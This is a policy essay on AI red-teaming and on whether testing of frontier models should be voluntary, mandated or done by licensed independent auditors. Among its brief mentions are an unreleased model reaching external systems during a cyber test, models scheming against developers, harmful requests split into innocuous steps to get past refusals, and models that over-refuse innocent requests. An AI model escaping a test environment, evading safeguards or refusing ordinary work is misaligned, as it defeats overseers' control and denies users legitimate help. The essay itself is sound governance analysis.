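Testing methods change faster than legislatures can act. In 2021 Microsoft's team worked mainly on ordinary application security. By 2023 the company was equipping its products with assistants that could search the web or read a user's files, and programs that could act on a user's behalf followed soon afterwards. A 2021 statute listing required tests would have covered little of this. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are still no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so legislators who prescribed a method would have to choose one before specialists had agreed.

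A required list also encourages companies to focus on the risks it names. Once a company has passed, further testing costs money and can only reveal problems. A Chinese provider has good reason to train its model on the 31 kinds of risk in the official assessment and less reason to look for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which a team connected a language model to speech software and showed that the combination could run a spoken scam from start to finish. A fixed set of written questions would probably not have revealed that.

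Supporters also argue that testers speak more freely when their findings are not treated as admissions of fault. The legal risk that can deter a company from testing can also distort what its testers write down. If a regulator can demand the record, lawyers may want to edit it first, or prefer that testers report problems by telephone. Lehane's 2025 letter asked for "strong protections" for anything companies shared with the government. It also asked for relief from state legislation. Lehane had counted 781 AI-related state bills so far that year.

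The effect on candour is plausible but hard to measure, because researchers can't count findings that nobody wrote down. It also doesn't depend on whether testing is mandatory, because a patient's lawyer can seek the records of a voluntary test too, and a legislature could require testing while limiting how courts use the results.

The other two arguments are stronger against detailed rules than against a general duty to test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, doesn't require providers to use a fixed method. As for minimum compliance, a company that would do only the minimum under a law has no obvious reason to do more under a pledge that sets no minimum.

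### Where outsiders come in

Supporters of developer-led testing also want outsiders involved. The Frontier Model Forum identifies three roles for outside assessments, which it says "complement – but do not replace" internal ones.

The Forum calls the first role confirmation. An outsider checks the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from results to conclusions. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous capability, for example, an evaluator might repeat that test. Someone reviewing a biological-weapons test might ask whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The Forum wants reviewers to watch for several reasoning errors, including "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence". A reader makes this error by taking a clean report as proof of safety.

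In robustness assessments, outsiders use their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks without help, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their developers. Adversarial testing by outsiders also counts as a robustness assessment. A conclusion becomes more credible if several groups reach it by different methods.

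Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own use without judging any of its claims. This can greatly improve the testing, but it gives the public no independent check. A developer that reports "third-party involvement" should therefore specify which of the three it means.

In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outside testers and how much access to give them. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work securely and to a high standard. That shortage is an argument for voluntary schemes in the short run, because a law can't immediately create qualified evaluators.

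Microsoft's recent statements describe a larger role for outsiders in testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, two government bodies that evaluate AI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) states that testing for national-security risks must be a joint effort with governments, because these institutes and the agencies they work with have expertise that companies lack.

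In July, Siva Kumar (2026), of Microsoft's red team, announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests when its own staff lack a language or technical skill. Siva Kumar calls outside expertise essential "in many cases".

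The gifts look modest. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reported the same amount for its own group. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. Microsoft attached no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence, but the gifts also give them no stated right to examine a particular product or delay its release.

### Who checks the developer

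The main objection is that a company testing its own product judges the results itself and can stop whenever it likes. Commercial pressure gives it reasons to stop early. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted reports from the same period that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be right, but outsiders had little means of checking. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it reveals.

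Supporters reply that developers have their own reasons to test well, because a company that releases a dangerous product can face lawsuits, bad press and cancelled contracts. Basu reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial argument at the signing of the Accord: "Safety is how trust is earned."

Companies do sometimes stop at considerable cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but only after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that case, the prospect of bad publicity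 evidently wasn't enough to make the company act on its own staff's warnings.

For liability to work, an injured person has to trace the harm to the product, win in court and collect the money. The family of a patience whom the triage assistant sent home with a heart attack might manage this, though the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer would probably blame one another. A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help could do more damage than the developer could pay for, and any damage beyond that point would cost the company nothing extra. The company must also remain open to lawsuits, but in his 2025 letter, Lehane asked for liability protections for companies that joined the voluntary scheme, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Granting these protections would weaken one of the pressures that are supposed to make voluntary testing work.

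A company has a reputational reason to avoid failures only if people would learn about them. OpenAI reviews and approves what its third-party evaluators publish about their assessments, and says it does so to check confidentiality and accuracy. Its payments to the evaluators never depend on the results, but an unfavourable result can't hurt OpenAI's reputation while it remains confidential.

Customers need to be able to tell careful testing from careless testing, and they need other suppliers to choose from. The Forum concedes that differences between evaluators' methods make results hard to compare. Customers must also care about the people who would be harmed. When an employer chooses a hiring program, the applicants the program wrongly rejects have no say in the purchase and may never learn why they failed.

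These conditions come closest to being met for products such as Microsoft's business software, much of which is sold to large customers that can often identify the cause of a data loss, sue and change supplier. They are least likely to be met for rare catastrophes and for people who never chose the system that harmed them.

OpenAI no longer treats voluntary testing as sufficient for frontier models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and calls on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements, including common testing and independent assessment. He still wants companies to write their own shared standards to supplement the law. His proposed frontier requirements would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems, so a small company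 selling a triage assistant would still decide for itself how thoroughly to test it.

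## The case for required testing by independent bodies

When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements in 2026, it moved towards a position that others had held for years. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, suggested in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that the riskiest AI systems might need outside audits and red-teaming. Supporters of this view want the law to require testing by someone other than the developer.

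Advocates of required testing argue largely from competition. A company that pays for months of outside testing takes on a cost that a careless rival avoids, and the rival can still advertise its model as safe. Customers who can't tell which company is careful have no reason to pay more for its model. Voluntary testing also lets companies decline, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

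Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out an unusually detailed plan for outside scrutiny. They want every frontier developer to be audited, though they expect insurers, investors and customers, as well as regulation, to help bring this about. Some of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business from such audits.

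### Why publishing more is not enough

Requiring companies to publish more, as California's SB 53 does, would cost less than independent testing but would not replace it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. Brundage and colleagues point out that a public account of exactly how a filter recognises questions about nerve agents would help people get round it, and that other details mean little to readers without expert knowledge. A developer may also use its most capable model only inside the company, where no customer can test it.

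Under their proposal, an auditor would see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents and that a safety committee approved the release. The auditor could attack the filter, confirm that customers use the same version, read the committee's records and interview its members. The auditor would then judge the findings against the developer's own policies, the law and good industry practice.

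Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer might guard its main product well but give selected partners a version with fewer safeguards, or it might loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help when a program splits the request into steps that each look harmless. A thief who copies the model from a poorly protected server can run it without the filters that the red team found hard to bypass.

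### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so the proposal assigns each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). This would let readers see how much the auditor checked and how much it accepted without checking.

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system and usually takes a few weeks. The auditors can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off some safety filters. They test for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming and see a few internal documents. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They take most of the company's statements at face value and could easily miss an ability that takes skill to elicit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level,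 and very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare written policy with what staff say happens, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Their red-teaming goes beyond the standard attacks. They should catch carelessness and hand-picked results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

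At AAL-3, or high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years and may look into anything. Auditors can inspect the models' inner workings, and they track the company's computing power to detect training runs it has not disclosed. This should expose most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume the company is acting in good faith. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, inspect hardware for tampering and red-team the verification system. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the researchers judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

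A law that required only "an independent audit" could therefore lead to anything from three weeks of queries to auditors working permanently inside the company. Most outside red-teaming today reaches the first level of this scale at best.

### Accountants, aircraft and medicines

Supporters often point out that society already relies on outside checks for products that few people could assess themselves. Financial auditors read a company's confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors use, which suggests that outsiders can scrutinize a company without making its secrets public. The alternative is to let companies certify themselves, and Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification, under commercial pressure, for part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

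Such checks also tended to arrive late in these industries. The United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale only after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, since industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not succeed commercially until federal action made them safer. This is a useful precedent for AI companies that now ask for regulation, although aviation's standards rose sharply only after later crashes.

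The analogy is weakest on what counts as passing. An accountant compares the books with accounting rules, and a drug trial measures whether patients with a particular disease do better. There is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose model. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress, sets a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

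Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion but might help someone kill a million people, and the verifier values each life at $10 million. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion, and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The verdict changes at 1 in 200, and the verifier can't determine from red-teaming whether the true chance is above or below that.

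AI systems also change more often than drugs or aircraft do, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new certification. In financial auditing, the failures of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. This danger could be greater in frontier AI, which has only a few large developers to audit.

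The comparison with medicines fits the hospital's triage assistant better than the model it is built on, because the assistant is used for one task and the hospital can count how many heart attacks it misses.

### The proposals before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as still in committee. The bill sorts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by size. "Large" developers have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and earned more than $50 million. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. They would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge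 whether the framework is good enough, which is harder and more useful than checking compliance with it. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad result.

Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the two.

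| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent evaluators | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers, plus yearly outside auditors for all large ones |
| Who licenses the testers | Nobody, though they register with the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, which can also revoke a licence |
| How often | Periodically | Verifiers report at least every six months |
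| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Similar thresholds, with a longer list of causes |

In both proposals, testers who find an imminent danger have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. A developer could release a model without waiting for a verifier to pass it, so neither proposal works like the approval of medicines.

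The difference over blocking matters most in an emergency. A FRONTIER Act order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Requiring a court's approval could help prevent officials from suspending a company's main product for political ends, but the draft seems to give up a great deal of speed for that protection.

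Licensing is the other main dispute. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI gave the critics' argument that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had earlier favoured more than the October draft contains. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the company's June 2026 policy framework stated that "self-assessment is not enough" and called for standards, licensing and pooled funding for evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) records that an Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless described the draft as representing that framework. The company has called the draft's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency,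 auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined more ambitious legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has already begun to admit voluntarily. It would also limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used for that work. The government could block risky training, whereas Anthropic's October draft covers only a model's release or use.

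Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democratic leaders have called for legislation but that the White House may resist.

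### Duties that public bodies already have

Neither bill would require anything of a small company that builds a triage assistant on someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues also leave such companies out of their plan, although they accept that hospitals and other sensitive settings need their own checks.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that US law already supplies much of the authority for those checks, at least in government. Federal agencies have long been required to measure their programmes' performance, gather evidence on whether policies work, and check the quality of what they buy. Ho and colleagues want agencies to apply these duties to AI throughout its use, with pilots, randomised trials and continued monitoring. They consider red-teaming too limited to be enough on its own.

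Recent instructions from the White House budget office also require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely effects, have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A federal veterans' hospital that bought the triage assistant would probably have to do all this, but a private hospital would not.

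The private hospital might even sign away its right to test the product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that nearly accepted a software licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations. For a federal agency, signing such a contract for a high-stakes system would conflict with the procurement rules. Existing law is therefore good evidence that compulsory evaluation is not a radical idea, but it does not bind private buyers, who can only treat it as an example. Even in government, Ho and colleagues see independence and money as the main obstacles.

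Outsiders can examine this kind of system in practice. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a review procedure on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible at each stage, examined data and test results, and scored both tools against a table of good practices, which they had to assemble themselves because existing methods often lacked concrete standards. They found problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two cases and six expert interviews can't show that the procedure makes systems safer, but this evidence suggests that independent review need not be limited to the largest laboratories.

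### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory testing worry that the law will lock in weak methods. The FRONTIER Act is designed to avoid this by licensing verifiers who propose their own methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, adds that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. The bill also requires revocation if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. These provisions largely answer the objection, but they leave a Commerce official with the hard judgement of which methods are adequate.

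A shortage of qualified testers is harder to fix by law. The Frontier Model Forum has noted how few organisations can do this work, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine. Supporters can reply that a legal duty would attract people to the field by creating steady demand. The FRONTIER Act allows some time for this, since the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department licenses the first one able to take on a client. But that single licence would start the one-year period for every developer then in the top tier. If there were still too few verifiers when the year ended, officials would face strong pressure to license weak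 ones.

Cost matters less for the companies these bills cover. A $1 million audit would be 0.01% of the $10 billion that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The thresholds are meant to spare smaller innovators, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Even a $300,000 audit could ruin a start-up with one medical product, so a law for high-risk applications would need cheaper tests or public money.

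The bill exempts small firms, and it lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training a dangerous model becomes cheaper, more developers will be able to build one without having to undergo an audit.

Anthropic is the main company suspected of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting Amodei set its terms, noting that Anthropic leads the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can afford audits more easily than a challenger. It might also prefer a weak law now to a strict one later, and Hashim interprets the October draft this way.

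Supporters can fairly answer that a voluntary scheme gives companies even more control, since they choose both the tester and the rules. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and Congress's watchdog to report each year on the verifiers' independence. These protections are real, but they would still depend on officials being willing to revoke the licence of a verifier that the industry likes.

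The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

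The FRONTIER Act is open to similar criticism. Its definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, covers only large-scale harm from a single incident. If a model led triage assistants in hundreds of hospitals to send home heart-attack patients one at a time, the harm might never meet that definition. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Without that protection, perhaps no one would take the job, since one lost case could bankrupt a small firm. But people harmed because a verifier was careless could recover nothing from it, although it would still risk its licence and reputation.

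## The case against relying on red-teaming

A law can make red-teaming compulsory, and even thorough, without making it suitable for every kind of harm. A third group of critics thinks the method is too narrow for policy to rely on it as heavily as it does, whether companies test voluntarily or under orders. They object mainly to what companies and officials conclude from the testing, and few want it to stop. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* that developers present red-teaming as proof of their responsibility and regulators rely on it to prevent social harms, yet the public knows very little about it.

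### Six exercises and 104 papers

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Feffer and Sinha, who in 2024 used public accounts to compare six exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON.

The exercises were all called red-teaming, but they had little else in common. Some organisers ran a single round of attacks, while others used each round to choose targets for the next. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for national security risks, but vaguer aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Two projects ran for six or seven months before release, and experts could sometimes attack a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers and visitors to the public event had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they tended to seek whatever harmful output was easiest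 to get and may not have tried harder attacks.

The public could see examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only one team released its full set of attacks. None disclosed the full cost. That omission is hard to justify on security grounds, since a budget helps an attacker far less than a working attack does, and outside groups need the figure to know whether they could afford a similar test.

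All six exercises found problems, and none ended in a decision not to release the model. Developers instead proposed or made repairs, often describing them in too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they had worked. Feffer and Sinha suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to block it.

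This is the study's most striking result, but the sample may exaggerate it. The cases came from a search of published reports and news stories, which would probably have missed any case where a red team persuaded a company to quietly drop a model.

The 104 research papers in the survey varied just as much. In 20, people wrote the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI models. Another 14 used programs that kept altering a prompt until an attack worked, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a language the model handles badly. The papers also made different assumptions about the attacker, who in some could only type questions and in others could tamper with the training data.

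Feffer and Sinha also sorted the papers by whether people agree that the behavior being tested for is harmful. Leaking someone's private information is wrong in any setting, but opinions differ on a violent image or an explanation of how bombs work. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with contested harms and 19 only with agreed ones. They think this balance is mistaken, partly because training against contested harms has produced models that refuse innocent requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke. Their point is weaker for high-risk applications. People may disagree about whether "see a doctor tomorrow" is an acceptable answer to chest pain, but a hospital still has to test how the model responds.

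### Security theatre and the question bank

Feffer and Sinha describe using red-teaming to answer every regulatory worry about a model as "security theatre", a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Each exercise covers a limited set of weaknesses, and a test that catches abusive replies may miss that the model will write phishing code. The criticism is aimed less at the testing than at letting a company announce that it has "red-teamed" a product without saying what it found or fixed, which turns the exercise into a stamp of approval.

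Companies themselves wanted clearer rules. When NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even firms with experience of it requested concrete guidance.

To make exercises harder to fake, Feffer and Sinha drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test. Beforehand, the organisers state which version of the system they will attack, which safeguards it has, which threat they are testing for and why they chose that threat over others. They also set the level of risk they would accept and the standard for success, and describe who is on the team and what might bias it. During the test, they record the testers' instructions, access, tools and time, and ask whether these match what a real adversary would have. Afterwards, they say who will see the report, what the work cost, how well it met the original standard, who will fix the problems and how anyone will know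 the fixes worked.

The early questions are the most useful because the organisers commit to their answers before they know the result. Suppose the hospital writes down that it will delay its triage assistant if any wording a patient might plausibly use gets a heart attack rated "not urgent". If testers then find such a wording, the vendor will have trouble arguing that one failure was always tolerable. But the question bank sets no minimum standard for the answers, so a vendor could truthfully reply that two of its engineers spent an afternoon on the test. Feffer and Sinha offer the bank as a starting point and have not yet shown that using it improves an exercise.

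### What has changed since 2024

The EU's documentation duty and California's required summaries have narrowed the reporting gap a little, but neither requires a company to tell the public how many hours or how much money a red-team exercise took. Feffer and Sinha list this first among the four things a report should contain at a minimum. The other three are whether the exercise met its goals, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the system went through.

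Test results have led a developer to stop work at least once, when OpenAI paused a large training run because a model had reached outside systems. Such an incident is harder to ignore than a list of findings, so the pause doesn't show that red teams now have much influence over releases.

Wan and colleagues' 2026 review showed that definitions remain unsettled. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 people who build and evaluate red-teaming datasets, the collections of attacks that many tests rely on. They conclude that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. A dataset built this way might contain thousands of hostile prompts but none like those a worried daughter would type on her father's behalf.

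### Who answers for the findings

Data & Society, an American institute that studies the social effects of technology, has published two critiques that focus more on accountability. The first, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, October 2023), argues that red-teaming works when everyone can agree that the tester has found a flaw. Everyone would agree that a chatbot has failed if it reveals a hidden credit card number. But red-teaming cannot settle what counts as fair lending, because one critic may want equal approval rates across groups and another may want equal treatment of people with equal incomes.

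They also argue that the company should commit staff and money to repairs before the test begins, and that people already harmed by a system in use need a way to seek redress. A red team cannot provide either of these. They write that its work also cannot serve as a "seal of approval", because it covers only the tests that someone ran.

The second critique, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. Singh and colleagues point out that red-teaming, unlike an audit, has no formal role in deciding whether a company has met a law or standard. Whether anyone acts on the findings depends on arrangements outside the exercise, which interviewees often found missing. Organisations rarely told hired testers what had been done about the problems. One practitioner called the exercise "kind of a waste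 of time" when developers had no process for using the results in their work.

Even a willing developer may not know how to fix a problem. Singh and colleagues give the example of Google, which tried to make its Gemini image generator less biased by adding words about diversity to users' requests. The generator then produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era soldiers. An interviewee who trains models also said that the people who know how to reduce a harm work far from the customers, while those close enough to prevent it often don't know how. The hospital has this problem, because its nurses will see the missed heart attacks but can't retrain the model, and the developer that could may never hear about them.

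Before a single failure can support a policy, someone has to check whether it belongs to a pattern. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," one interviewee told Singh and colleagues. He compared the method to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result probably means you have the disease and a negative one is little evidence that you don't. Singh and colleagues also cite a 1972 report on computer security, which warned that if a team of attackers fails to break in, "the security state of the system is unknown".

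Critics also object that public red-teaming lets people test a system that a company has already built but gives them no say in whether or how to build it. Patients could show that the triage assistant misreads their dialect without influencing whether it replaces a nurse's initial assessment. One student who took part at DEF CON welcomed the chance to shift power but worried that companies were "just harvesting data".

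Singh and colleagues still value red-teaming events as a way to educate the public, but they would start from people's experience of harm. They would ask whether a person used the system within its rules and expected it to be safe, and whether society would consider that expectation reasonable. A patient who describes chest pain as "indigestion" and trusts the system's answer would have a good case on both counts, even though he wasn't attacking the system. Twenty-six interviews show that people who do red-teaming share the critics' doubts, but not how often companies ignore their testers.

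### A finding is not a decision

The British government heard a similar warning before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. That September, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, held a workshop to inform the government's thinking. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion, and one of the main points was that red-teaming is "not a governance mechanism in itself". Governance has to settle who must act on a risk, by when, and who can overrule them. Even if a red team reports that the triage assistant missed a stroke, the hospital may have nobody with the authority to switch it off.

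The participants thought red-teaming was useful for known risks but weak on unknown risks and on chronic ones, which build up slowly. For example, after three years of using the assistant, nurses might get out of practice at spotting emergencies without obvious signs, and no amount of prompting before launch would reveal that.

Testers looking for missed emergencies may well discover a phrasing that nobody expected to cause one, but they are less likely to notice a type of harm that nobody has imagined. This distinction could reconcile the workshop participants' doubt about unknown risks with the usual claim that red-teaming finds what nobody expected. It is plausible but unproven, because the workshop report records opinions and tests none of them.

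### Testing the organisation and its plans

Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in an existing model, although failures can stem from decisions made long before anyone wrote code. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At each stage, a red team should ask what the organisation has done or left undone that could lead to failure in real conditions. During maintenance, for instance, staff who receive too many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones. Once an AI assistant is retired, nurses may carry over their beliefs about what it could do and trust its replacement too much.

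They recommend combining red-teaming with ordinary testing, sharing reports of flaws between companies, studying how several AI agents behave together, and watching for gradual changes in behaviour after release. They admit that all this is hard to coordinate, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that the necessary tools do not exist yet. Two of the three researchers belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which co-produced the 2025 Data & Society study, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

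Industry accepts part of this argument in writing. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) describes the practice as covering data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's outputs. However, if red-teaming includes everything from the first planning meeting to the deletion of old records, as the wider proposal suggests, it becomes hard to tell from risk management in general, and the vagueness that Feffer and Sinha complained of gets worse.

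*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes red-teaming the decision to adopt AI. Testers would examine the plan's assumptions about finances, dependence on suppliers, legal exposure and who would answer for a mistake, and grade each one as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. A hospital's board might learn that the claim "the assistant will shorten waiting times" is based on a pilot, but that the vendor has only asserted that "a nurse will have time to check every suggestion".

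Janssen, who works at a firm called Apparens, proposes that an independent board committee commission the red-teaming. Managers could correct factual errors but not soften the findings, and the testers could have no financial interest in the plan going ahead. The board would then record its decision and reasons, which would answer the complaint that findings disappear. Janssen presents the design as untested and warns that it would be too expensive for routine, low-risk uses. It would also not establish that a system is safe or legal.

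### What red-teaming still adds

The best reply to the critics comes from Feffer and Sinha's own evidence. In all six cases, developers had already evaluated the models by other means, such as automatic scores for toxic language, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks, and red-teaming still revealed harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A company that dropped red-teaming because it proves too little would therefore know less about its product. These cases do not show how much the red teams themselves missed.

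Other methods also have faults. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, notes that developers can train a model on the questions used in a benchmark. The institute concludes that no model evaluation can establish by itself that a model is safe in use. Most of the critics therefore want to supplement red-teaming.

| Addition | Who proposes it | What it could tell the hospital |
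|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and public consultation | Friedler and colleagues | Which patients stand to lose from the assistant |
| Study of routine practices, borrowed from safety engineering | Singh and colleagues | Whether staff have come to treat a warning sign as normal |
| A risk-management framework | Hicks and colleagues | Who must act on a finding |
| Monitoring for gradual change | Majumdar and colleagues | Whether the assistant is getting worse |
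| Incident reporting | Ada Lovelace Institute | What has gone wrong elsewhere |
| Graded review of assumptions | Janssen | Which parts of the plan lack evidence |

Critics disagree about what the law should require. Feffer and Sinha want more official guidance and requirements for red-teaming itself. Participants at the RAND workshop thought any mandate should cover a company's whole approach to managing risk rather than centre on one method. That would let a hospital vendor choose measurement over red-teaming where measurement works better, but it would also let vendors choose whichever method is easiest.

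The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to have the power to block models or applications that appear unsafe. But it ranked compulsory testing before release as the least workable in 2024 of three official uses of evaluations, behind exploring risks in general and investigating a particular company or model. Monitoring and incident reports avoid some of the difficulty of predicting harm because they deal with harm that has already happened, so they can't replace red-teaming a triage assistant before patients use it.

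## What a successful attack proves and what a clean report proves

Suppose a tester describes a heart attack to a hospital's triage assistant and it answers "not urgent". A colleague types the same words and gets the same answer. The hospital now knows that the assistant can miss a heart attack, and no number of correct answers to other patients will change that. If the two testers had instead spent a month looking for such a wording without success, the hospital would know only that their search had found nothing, and the fault might still be there.

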